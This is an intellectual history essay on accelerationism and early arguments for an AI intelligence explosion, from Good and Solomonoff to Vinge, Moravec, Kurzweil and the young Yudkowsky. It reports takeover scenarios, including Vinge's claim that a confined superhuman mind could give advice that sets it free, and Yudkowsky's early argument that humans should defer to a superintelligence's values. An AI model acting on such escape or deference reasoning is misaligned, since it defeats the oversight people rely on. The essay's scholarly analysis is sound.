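# Accelerationist thought and the early arguments for AI takeoff: an intellectual history

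## Two traditions of thought about runaway change

Accelerationism is a family of views that people should intensify the self-reinforcing growth of technology and capitalism, or that they cannot stop it. These views go back to philosophers of capitalism in France in the early 1970s. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in machine intelligence that some writers expect once machines can design better machines. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who described it in 1965, and science-fiction writers did much to spread it.

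Both traditions describe a process that speeds itself up until people no longer control it. For Good's successors, the process is a series of machines, each of which designs the next. For the accelerationists, it is a whole economy, in which markets pay for new technology and new technology enlarges markets. This similarity raises the question of whether either group took its idea from the other or both drew on a common source. It also raises the question of whether the two theories are about the same thing, since theories with the same structure can have different subjects. Both questions matter today. Toby Ord (2026) reports in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that leading AI companies talk increasingly of having an AI system design and build its successor, and since 2022 a movement called effective accelerationism has wanted AI to grow as fast as possible.

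### Negative and positive feedback

Both traditions share the idea of feedback, a term from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things that took shape in the 1940s. A thermostat is the usual example of negative feedback. It turns the heating on when the room cools below a chosen temperature and off when the room has warmed up. Any departure from the chosen temperature triggers a correction, so the temperature stays within a narrow range.

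In positive feedback, a process's output increases the rate of the process. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms and release more neutrons. The reaction dies away if each splitting causes fewer than one further splitting on average, but if the average is above one, it grows until something outside the loop stops it. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes how Enrico Fermi raised the average above one on 2 December 1942, under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. He had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches, which raised the average to about 1.0006. Radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold, before he shut the pile down. The margin between a working reactor and an explosion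 is slightly more than half a percent, and Fermi stayed within it because he had calculated beforehand how the pile would behave.

Writers on both sides use these same examples. In his 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, the British philosopher Nick Land gives the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples of negative feedback, and describes capitalism as a positive circuit in which commerce and industry excite each other. He illustrates an explosion with the hydrogen bomb, in which a fission charge sets off a fusion reaction. In 2007, on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky had compared self-improving intelligence to "a chain of nuclear fissions gone critical". This shared imagery is weak evidence of influence, because anyone illustrating a runaway loop after 1945 could use the bomb as an example. Land also doesn't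 say what quantity grows in his circuit or how fast, whereas the writers on AI tried to specify both.

### The growth equation

Let I stand for the level of machine intelligence and t for time in years. The simplest model of self-improvement makes the growth of I depend on I itself:

dI/dt = k × I^p

The left-hand side is the speed at which I is growing. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent p fixes how strongly the present level feeds back into growth. With p = 0 there is no feedback and I rises in a straight line. With p = 0.5, doubling I raises the speed of growth by about 41 percent; with p = 1 it doubles the speed, and with p = 2 it quadruples it. Take k = 0.1 a year and a starting value of 1:

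| Exponent | Formula for I | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | (1 + t/20)² | 1.103 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| p = 1 | e^(t/10) | 1.105 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| p = 2 | 1/(1 − t/10) | 1.111 | 2 | 10 | grown without limit |

The doubling times explain the last entry. When p = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 6.9 years. When p = 2, the first doubling takes five years, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. This infinite series of doublings adds up to ten years, so I passes every finite value before the tenth year ends. Mathematicians call a point where a quantity stops having a finite value a singularity. Any p above 1 produces one, because each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. The singularity can still be far off, and with p = 1.1 and the same k it comes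 in year 100.

After one year the three curves differ by less than one percent. Nobody can measure intelligence that finely, so we could learn little from early data about which curve a real process was on.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, and Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), treats such a point as a sign that some factor missing from the model must take over first. Human population is an example. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the very long run its growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which is the equation with p = 2. Sandberg notes that population left this hyperbolic path in the 1970s. A curve of this kind can therefore fit a long stretch of history and then fail well before its singular date. This is little comfort to anyone worried about AI, since a process can be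 dangerous even if it stops far short of infinity.

Ord has two further objections to reading much into the exponent. First, the power law is only one possible form of growth. If growth is proportional to I multiplied by its own logarithm, I eventually grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. He also argues that a singularity requires the generation time, the time for one trip round the loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the generation time is fixed, no sequence of improvements, however large, produces a singularity. Fermi's pile, the standard picture of an intelligence explosion, fits this argument because its doubling time stayed at two minutes, which makes its growth exponential.

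Ord points out that several recent models replace the variable I with computational efficiency, which is easier to quantify, and therefore describe something closer to an explosion in the supply of AI labour than an explosion in intelligence.

### Takeoff and the three senses of "singularity"

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found some accounts of a singularity that lasts a few hours and others that spread it over decades. Sandberg also distinguishes a local takeoff, by one system or a small group, from a global one that involves the whole economy. The economist Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these questions online in 2008, with Yudkowsky arguing for a sudden, local takeoff.

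A takeoff can be fast without a mathematical singularity. Exponential growth with a doubling time of one week multiplies a quantity by about a thousand in ten weeks. The speed of a takeoff depends on how long each pass through the feedback loop takes, which depends on what the loop includes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop through software, where the delay is the time needed to train a new model, from loops through chip design and chip production, where the longest delay is building factories.

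"Singularity" has been used more loosely than "takeoff". In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and the approach of "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Half a century later Sandberg counted nine meanings of the word. Three of them matter most, and Yudkowsky explains how they differ most clearly in his post for MIRI.

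In the first sense, the singularity is accelerating change. Technology speeds up its own development, typically along smooth exponential curves, so forecasters can put approximate dates on future inventions. Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this view. The second sense is a limit to prediction. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that nobody can foresee what minds smarter than their own will do, just as a spectator who could predict Deep Blue's next chess move would have to play as well as Deep Blue. The third sense is Good's intelligence explosion, in which minds that have been improved use their greater intelligence to improve themselves again.

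The three claims support one another in their modest forms, but Yudkowsky argued that their strong forms conflict. Extending today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, means predicting what Vinge holds to be unpredictable. It also assumes that progress keeps its old pace after faster minds have taken over the research, which believers in an intelligence explosion deny. Exponential growth also has no singular moment, because an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it.

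Eden is more conciliatory, and finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account. He traces the word "singularity" to black holes, whose event horizon hides whatever lies behind it. This origin fits Vinge's use of the word but fits the 1958 remark less well, since "essential singularity" is a standard term in the mathematics of complex functions and von Neumann was a mathematician. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word in its modern use and says it originally meant a limit to prediction. Ulam's sentence, written thirty-five years before Vinge's best-known essay on the subject, already contains both the acceleration and the limit.

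### The word "accelerationism"

The other tradition, accelerationism, got its present name only in 2010, when Benjamin Noys, a British critical theorist who opposed it, used the word in *The Persistence of the Negative*. The word had already appeared in Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967), in which the Accelerationists want to share advanced technology that a ruling caste, posing as Hindu gods on a colonised planet, keeps to itself. Noys had read the novel but forgotten that the word was in it, as he admits in *Malign Velocities* (2014). In the 1990s, when he first read Land and his colleagues at the University of Warwick, he had tried the label "Deleuzian Thatcherism".

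Noys aimed the term at three French works: Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Jean-François Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* (1974) and Jean Baudrillard's *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976). Marx had written that capital is itself the real barrier to capitalist production. According to Noys's definition, as reproduced in an e-flux essay, these writers replied that the way to crash through the barrier was to turn capitalism against itself. Later accelerationists most often quote a passage from *Anti-Oedipus* in which Deleuze and Guattari ask whether the revolutionary path is to leave the world market or to go further into it, and answer with a phrase from Nietzsche, "accelerate the process". Steven Shaviro (2015), in *Accelerationism Without Accelerationism*, summarizes the position Noys rejected as the belief that things have to get worse before they can get better.

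That summary fits few of the people who later adopted the name. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams used it in a 2013 manifesto to mean using capitalism's technology to build a society beyond capitalism. Land also adopted it, but he sees no better state beyond capitalism, because for him intensifying capitalism and destroying it are the same thing. The effective accelerationists want more technology and more energy and do not object to the market. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023), a blogger's history of the movement, fairly calls accelerationism "a promiscuous term".

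Even Noys, who coined the term "accelerationism", has trouble defining it consistently. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) defines it as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thought in order to reach a postcapitalist future. That definition would exclude both Land and the effective accelerationists, yet in the same essay Noys treats the right-wing, pro-capitalist kind as the one that has lasted. A definition wide enough for actual usage has to rest on the positions' shared belief in the self-reinforcing growth of technology and capitalism, and leave open where the growth leads.

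Since the late 2010s, white supremacists have used "accelerationism" in a separate sense, for terrorism meant to deepen social conflict until society collapses. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 used the word in a heading of his manifesto. Noys likens this strategy to that of the Italian far right in the 1970s, whose violence was meant to bring on authoritarian rule. Some analysts think the word reached these circles through Land's later, anti-democratic writing. The programme came from older neo-Nazi literature. It has no theory of self-improving technology or of markets, and it plays no further part in the history of either tradition.

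### Chronology, 1958–2026

| Year | Work or event | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Ulam's tribute to von Neumann | Earliest well-known use of "singularity" for runaway technical change |
| 1965 | Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" | Introduces the intelligence explosion |
| 1972 | Deleuze and Guattari, *Anti-Oedipus* | Source of "accelerate the process" |
| 1993 | Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity" | Makes the singularity a limit to prediction |
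| 1995 | The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) forms at Warwick | Land and others join French theory to cybernetics and science fiction |
| 2005 | Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | Brings accelerating change to a mass readership |
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate takeoff online | Sets sudden, local takeoff against gradual, widespread growth |
| 2010 | Noys, *The Persistence of the Negative*; workshop on accelerationism at Goldsmiths, London | Names accelerationism in order to criticise it |
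| 2013 | Srnicek and Williams, "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" | Claims the name for the left |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Gives the danger of takeoff a book-length philosophical treatment |
| 2022 | Effective accelerationism begins online | Turns acceleration into a slogan among technologists |
| 2023 | Vitalik Buterin proposes defensive accelerationism | Would speed up protective technologies first |
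| 2026 | Ord, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* | Separates faster-than-exponential growth from a true singularity |

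## The argument for an intelligence explosion, from Good to Vinge

Ulam recorded von Neumann's remark about an approaching singularity but gave no reason for expecting one. In the full sentence, which Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), accelerating technology leads toward a point after which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman minds. Predictions of that kind were already half a century old when Ulam wrote. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later extended the law to thought itself and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

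In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", the mathematician Alan Turing argued that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human beings, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list the lecture among the earliest discussions of the subject. However, Turing expected machines to pull ahead through learning and conversation, and he did not argue that they would design their own successors.

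### Good's argument

I. J. Good had been Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, where the two men talked about intelligent machines, according to the documentary filmmaker James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good reasoned that a good enough machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He expected it to be sudden because he thought no artificial brain would be much use until it was close to some critical size, so very little time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the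 transition and let people adapt. This may be the earliest argument for preferring a slow takeoff.

Later writers usually quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
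3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Each new machine is a better designer than the last, and the improvements do not shrink so fast, or take so long, that the series stalls.
5. Conclusion: there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good states all of this except the fourth step. The third is sounder than it may look. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design, and it designs better than people do, then its best design will be better than itself, unless nothing better is possible. But this gives only one improvement, of unknown size. On a scale where the best human designer scores 100, the first ultraintelligent machine might score 150. If each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the next machines score 175, 187.5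 and 193.75, and no machine ever reaches 200. If each improvement is a fifth larger than the one before, the tenth machine scores about 1,400. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, but only the second case is an explosion. The argument therefore depends on the returns to better design not shrinking too fast, a condition that the exponent in the growth equation also expresses.

Good came closest to defending this claim in his reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He had proposed a similar progression in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he argued that the hard part was building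 a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but from there a small percentage increase would reach that of the baby Newton. These are reasons to think that the first step past human level is cheap, but they are little evidence about the cost of the tenth.

He also answered an objection from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. This is recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the abilities it uses to improve itself.

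### Docility, dates and a change of mind

Good wrote that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Barrat points out that people who quote the passage often leave this condition out. The condition is odd, because the machine must already be obedient to give honest advice on keeping it obedient. In the IBM lecture, Good had said that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, though he did not say how. His 1965 paper compares the machine's value with that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, which someone had put at 100,000 million pounds or more. It suggests that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain". By the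 time of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he was proposing an association to deal with the dangers.

Good's predicted dates were all too early. In 1958 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or until some time between about 1972 and 1988. In 1962 he named 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the century. He badly underestimated how hard such a machine would be to build, but this does not refute his argument, which concerns what happens after the first one exists. He did better on its design, predicting a very large artificial neural network, partly trained by reinforcement and highly skilled in language.

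The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good reversed this in a short third-person autobiography he wrote in 1998 for an IEEE Computer Society award. He wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people are lemmings. Nobody read the text aloud at the ceremony, and it is known through Barrat, who quotes a copy he got from Good's former assistant. Good had been more hopeful about rivalry in 1962, when he supposed that if America and Russia each built a machine, the two would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

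### Solomonoff's infinity point

Good gave no equation for the intelligence explosion. Ray Solomonoff, an American who had studied physics and worked on machine learning, supplied one in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He imagined a time when machines could do computer science about as well as people, and asked what would happen if someone kept buying more of them.

Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human profession counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. R is annual spending on artificial researchers, so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human profession in a year at the starting price. Then:

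dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The first equation says that the community grows by the amount of computing power people buy for it. The second says that the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. The cost of computing had been halving about every four years with a community of size 1, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. With twice as many researchers, the cost halves in two years. Together the equations give:

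dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because c is squared, this behaves like the growth equation with an exponent of 2, and c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff gave the waiting time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. The exact solutions are slightly shorter, at 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting the budget by 99% therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

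To estimate a date for this, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would then have cost 100 billion dollars, but only 100 million after forty years of falling prices. Spending ten million a year from that point corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity point at about 2036. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold, not infinitely, and compared the effect to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all in one year. In the exact solution for R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to grow tenfold and 10.9 years to grow a hundredfold, so most of the growth comes in the final year.

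Solomonoff himself said that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are no longer valid. He thought the weak point was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling forever. Past falls had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and expecting more beyond those already in sight was only "a faith based on performance of the past". A small change to this assumption removes the infinity. If each halving of the cost takes twice as much research as the one before, the second equation becomes dx/dt = A × c, and growth is exponential in the long run, with a doubling about every five years when R = 0.1. If each halving takes more than twice as much research as the last, growth is slower than exponential.

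He also assumed no delay between the idea for a better computer and the computer itself. Any fixed delay, such as the time to build a factory, also removes the infinity, which is Ord's point about generation times.

### Vinge's routes and dates

Vernor Vinge first wrote about the singularity in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, in a piece he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling" at the subject. Fisher and Severini report that in this piece he was more certain that the singularity would happen than of what would cause it, since he held that nobody could yet predict the technical process and that it did not matter.

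Ten years later, in a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Someone might build a computer that was awake and more intelligent than people. A large network might wake up, together with its users. The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge thought that networks and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, were probably an easier route than pure AI, because they built on human minds, in which evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He thought the internet was advancing fastest of the projects he listed and might bring on the singularity first.

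Three of the four routes depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on its steady improvement. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range that now has about four years left. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within the next thirty.

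Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain how fast change would then come. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us. But Vinge doubted that speed alone was enough, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought a mind that was better in kind would be far stranger than one that was only faster, and that this made the future unpredictable. A contributor to a later online debate, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, replied that much simpler creatures predict the parts of human behaviour that matter to them, so people might foresee some simple things about minds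 far above their own.

### Why competition defeats prohibition

Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would keep people building something that might end their control. Good and Solomonoff had not asked why people would do this. In his view, every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He concluded that if the singularity is possible, it will happen, even if every government understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it.

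Vinge made a similar case against safety measures. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines with physical barriers or rules and still use their results. Vinge replied that a mind a million times faster than its keepers, with almost two years to think for each minute of theirs, could come up with helpful advice that would also set it free. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the more dangerous model. This is a serious problem for Good's condition that the machine be docile, because a docile machine protects nobody if a rival has a stronger one that is not.

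Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea of a race to D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), in which the United States and the Soviet Union compete to build superintelligent computers and one of the machines takes over the planet. In 1993, Vinge turned this idea into a general argument that bans are useless.

Vinge's argument from competition works best for the intermediate steps. A better program for designing chips makes money for its owner immediately and frightens nobody, and Vinge names no point at which the danger would become obvious. The argument is weaker for the last step, because coming first is an advantage only if the winner can control the machine. A government sure of losing control would gain nothing by racing, so Vinge's claim that terrified governments would carry on regardless needs further explanation. Disagreement about the risk could explain it, since a government that thinks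 the risk is small will go ahead and may push the others to follow. Vinge also assumes, without arguing for it, that no agreement could bind everyone.

Competition makes takeoff a social process as well as a technical one. In Good's version, people start the loop, and then each machine designs the next without them. Solomonoff's equations still depend on people, because R is the amount that someone decides to spend each year. If R is zero and c starts at 1, the community never grows, however cheap computing becomes. By Vinge's argument, R would not be zero, because each rival spends in response to the others. If one side's success also makes the others spend more, R rises too, and the feedback runs through governments and companies as well as machines. An enforceable agreement could then stop a takeoff, just as a physical limit could, and anyone forecasting takeoff has to forecast how rivals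 will behave. Fisher and Severini suggest calling this mechanism a "competition explosion", alongside the intelligence explosion. Vinge thought people could not prevent the singularity but could influence the conditions in which it began.

### Early objections and replies

The most direct objection to Good's unstated premise is that returns diminish. In a note printed with Good's 1962 essay, an editor of the volume warned that some scientific problems, such as psychical research, might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little progress for a long time. Good himself had raised the possibility of a ceiling on machine intelligence. He thought it unlikely, and added that specially bred human geniuses might be able to remove it. The programs of the time gave his view little support. Solomonoff reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their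 General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko had succeeded in several fields but could not find good rules of thumb for improving itself. Lenat was optimistic and kept working on it.

If this objection were right, Vinge wrote, hardware would stop improving sometime in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would have very powerful computers that never "woke up", and this would be both a golden age and the end of progress.

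Other doubts concerned physical limits. Good estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars, and doubted that anyone would provide even a small fraction of that before seeing a working machine. He answered that electronic parts would run about a million times faster than neurons, so the machine might need fewer parts than a brain has neurons. But nobody knew how much computing a brain does. Vinge reports that some participants at a 1992 workshop thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power, while others thought a single neuron might do so much computing that the gap was a factor of ten billion. At Solomonoff's rate of improvement, closing the smaller gap would take forty years and the larger one about 130.

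In a note to the 1962 essay, Good wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, as companies and countries can, which might explain why genius seems close to madness. He preferred the simpler explanations that geniuses are often mistreated when young and that human heads cannot get much bigger without making people top-heavy. He and Solomonoff both thought machines would cooperate better than people, who have to communicate through speech, which is slow. Solomonoff also claimed that a machine with n times the computing power would do much more than n times as much science, because all its parts would have rapid access to one another. Neither had any evidence from large machines, and Good's notes cite R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments on small networks can mislead.

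Vinge also mentions Roger Penrose and John Searle, who denied that a computer could have a mind. Searle's argument does little to weaken Good's, because Searle denied that a program could understand anything, while Good's argument requires only a machine that performs intellectual tasks well.

A harder objection is that intelligence may be many abilities rather than one. Good himself wrote that machines were better at fast, accurate calculation and people at imagination, and he expected partnerships between the two to do the best work until an ultraintelligent machine arrived. He answered the objection by defining that machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including machine design, but this makes the first premise much harder to satisfy. Solomonoff required only a machine that matches people in a few fields, with computer science among the first. That is enough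 if designing computers is a fairly self-contained skill. If it also takes judgement about materials, factories and what people will pay for, a machine that excels only at computer science would still have to wait for people in every round of improvement.

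## The case for reaching the singularity as soon as possible

In 1965 Good wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine early, but he hardly argued for hurrying. Several writers in the United States did so between 1988 and 2000. They accepted that humans would lose control of machines, much as Good and Vinge had forecast, and many of them wanted this to happen sooner, though nobody yet called this view accelerationism.

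### Machines as heirs

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. He estimated that the human brain performs about ten trillion calculations a second by comparing the retina's work with that of computer vision programs and scaling up to the whole brain. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. He predicted that robots would take over human work and eventually maintain and design themselves. Moravec called them mind children because they would inherit human culture but not human genes. He thought people might join them by having a robot surgeon replace the brain piece by piece with a running simulation.

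Moravec argued that people had little choice about hurrying, because societies compete as organisms do and those that automate fastest will outgrow the rest. Vinge used a similar argument five years later to argue that bans would fail. Moravec also gave people a reason not to mind being surpassed by machines, since parents do not usually feel defeated when their children surpass them. This is comforting only if the machines inherit something people value, and competition does not guarantee that. It would also favor machines that dropped any part of human culture that slowed their growth.

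### The Extropians and spontaneous order

The British-born philosopher Max More started the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988 with Tom Morrow, and an institute and a lively mailing list grew up around it. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Extropians want to increase it. The 1993 version of the principles listed boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The 1998 version replaced spontaneous order with "open society".

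The economist Friedrich Hayek made spontaneous order a central idea of free-market thought. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) summarizes Hayek's view as saying that markets produce a better order than conscious planning because they can process more information than people can. Anyone who applies this view to technology will distrust officials who want to decide which inventions are safe. Pueyo reports that Kurzweil drew such a conclusion about AI in 2005, when he wrote that an open free-market system gives the best chance of aligning AI with human interests. Pueyo objects that competition selects for firms that grow, and that growth need not benefit people once machines can do the firms' work and make their decisions.

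Hayek's idea is also difficult to apply to a takeoff. Markets correct shortages through negative feedback, since a high price attracts more supply, which brings the price down again. An intelligence explosion is positive feedback, so markets' success at correcting shortages is weak evidence that a takeoff left to itself would turn out well.

In 2004 More turned the Extropian attitude into a rule for policy, which he called the "proactionary principle." It was a reply to the precautionary principle, which many environmental laws follow and which permits restrictions on a technology before anyone has proved that it does harm. More's principle puts the burden of proof on those who want a restriction, and requires them to count the benefits it would prevent as well as the harms. This is reasonable where people can correct their mistakes, as when a regulator withdraws a harmful drug. It works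 less well for a technology whose first serious accident might leave no one alive to correct it.

### Kurzweil's trend and Good's loop

The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his case for the singularity on what he called the law of accelerating returns. As Fisher and Severini explain it, Kurzweil concedes that any single technology improves exponentially for a time and then levels off, forming an S-curve. But each technology builds on its predecessors, and the resulting "cascade of S-curves" adds up to steady exponential growth. Suppose three successive technologies each take ten years to make computing ten times as powerful, from 1 to 10, then to 100, then to 1,000. On an ordinary graph, each curve rises ten times as far as the one before it, but the rate of growth stays the same, with computing power doubling about every three years.

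Kurzweil extended this pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a fusion of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, which he called our destiny. The cosmic part of the curve is much less well supported than the part about computers. People who list historical milestones know more about recent ones and are likely to include more of them, which makes change appear to speed up.

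Kurzweil's argument, like Good's, relies on feedback, because each technology helps people build the next. Kurzweil extrapolates from the historical record, which lets him name a date but also means that a long stall in the record would count against him. Good argues from what a single future machine could do, so centuries of slow progress before that machine would not weaken his argument. Only Good expects the pace to change once machines take over the research. His argument therefore gives a reader who wants the singularity a specific goal, building the first such machine, whereas if Kurzweil is right, the singularity will arrive in the ordinary course of progress.

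A later objection to both men's arguments, from a blog post by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, is that exponential improvement in hardware need not produce exponential improvement in ability. Computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially for more than thirty years, while the Elo ratings of chess programs, which measure playing strength, rose in a straight line. The force of this objection depends on the scale, however, because a straight line in Elo is also exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64 percent of the time, and every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

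### Yudkowsky's reasons for speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known person warning against superhuman AI, was at first the most determined advocate of reaching the singularity quickly. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalls reading a paragraph by Vinge in a library book and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, at seventeen, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message to the Extropians' mailing list, announced the essay and gave its interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

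*Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes a few lines in which Yudkowsky combined a hardware trend like Kurzweil's with Good's loop of machines designing better machines. He took the trend of computing speed doubling every two years to mean that it doubles with every two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are themselves computers, each doubling then halves the time needed for the next. Starting from machines that think at human speed, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the whole infinite series takes four. Like Solomonoff, Yudkowsky assumed that no doubling needs more thought than the last and that nothing else, such as building a factory, causes a delay.

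Yudkowsky (2000) redefined the term "Singularitarian" in *The Singularitarian Principles*, dated January 2000 and revised in April 2001. People had used it for anyone who thought that technology would cause a singularity. He used it for someone who considers a greater-than-human intelligence desirable and works to create one. He also required Singularitarians to want the singularity for everyone, and to count another person's success in building the AI as their own.

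He wanted to reach the singularity soon partly because about 150,000 people died every day, and he believed that a superintelligence could end death along with poverty, cruelty and every other evil. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live to see it.

He also feared that molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines atom by atom, would arrive before superintelligence. He thought it was certain to cause a very short global war. Sooner or later, he argued, someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people could choose only which came first. He preferred a superintelligence because it could at least have a conscience. Since he opposed any attempt to suppress nanotechnology, speeding up AI was the only way left to change the order.

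His third reason was that a greater mind would find the right values. In 1998 Yudkowsky was still sure that the "Powers", as he called such minds, would be ethical, though he had stopped believing that this guaranteed human survival. The later *Principles* argue for trusting them on the grounds that morality is a matter of deciding well, which is what intelligence does. Almost everyone in the past, including Yudkowsky's younger self, lacked arguments that would have changed their minds, so people alive now are probably missing some too. A much greater mind would know more of those arguments. If it concluded that humanity should end, people who understood the question as well as it did would agree.

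This argument works only if there are moral facts that a greater mind could discover, and if that mind would act on them. Yudkowsky admitted that there might be no objective morality, in which case he would choose endless growth for every human being. But the argument would then give a machine no reason to choose the same.

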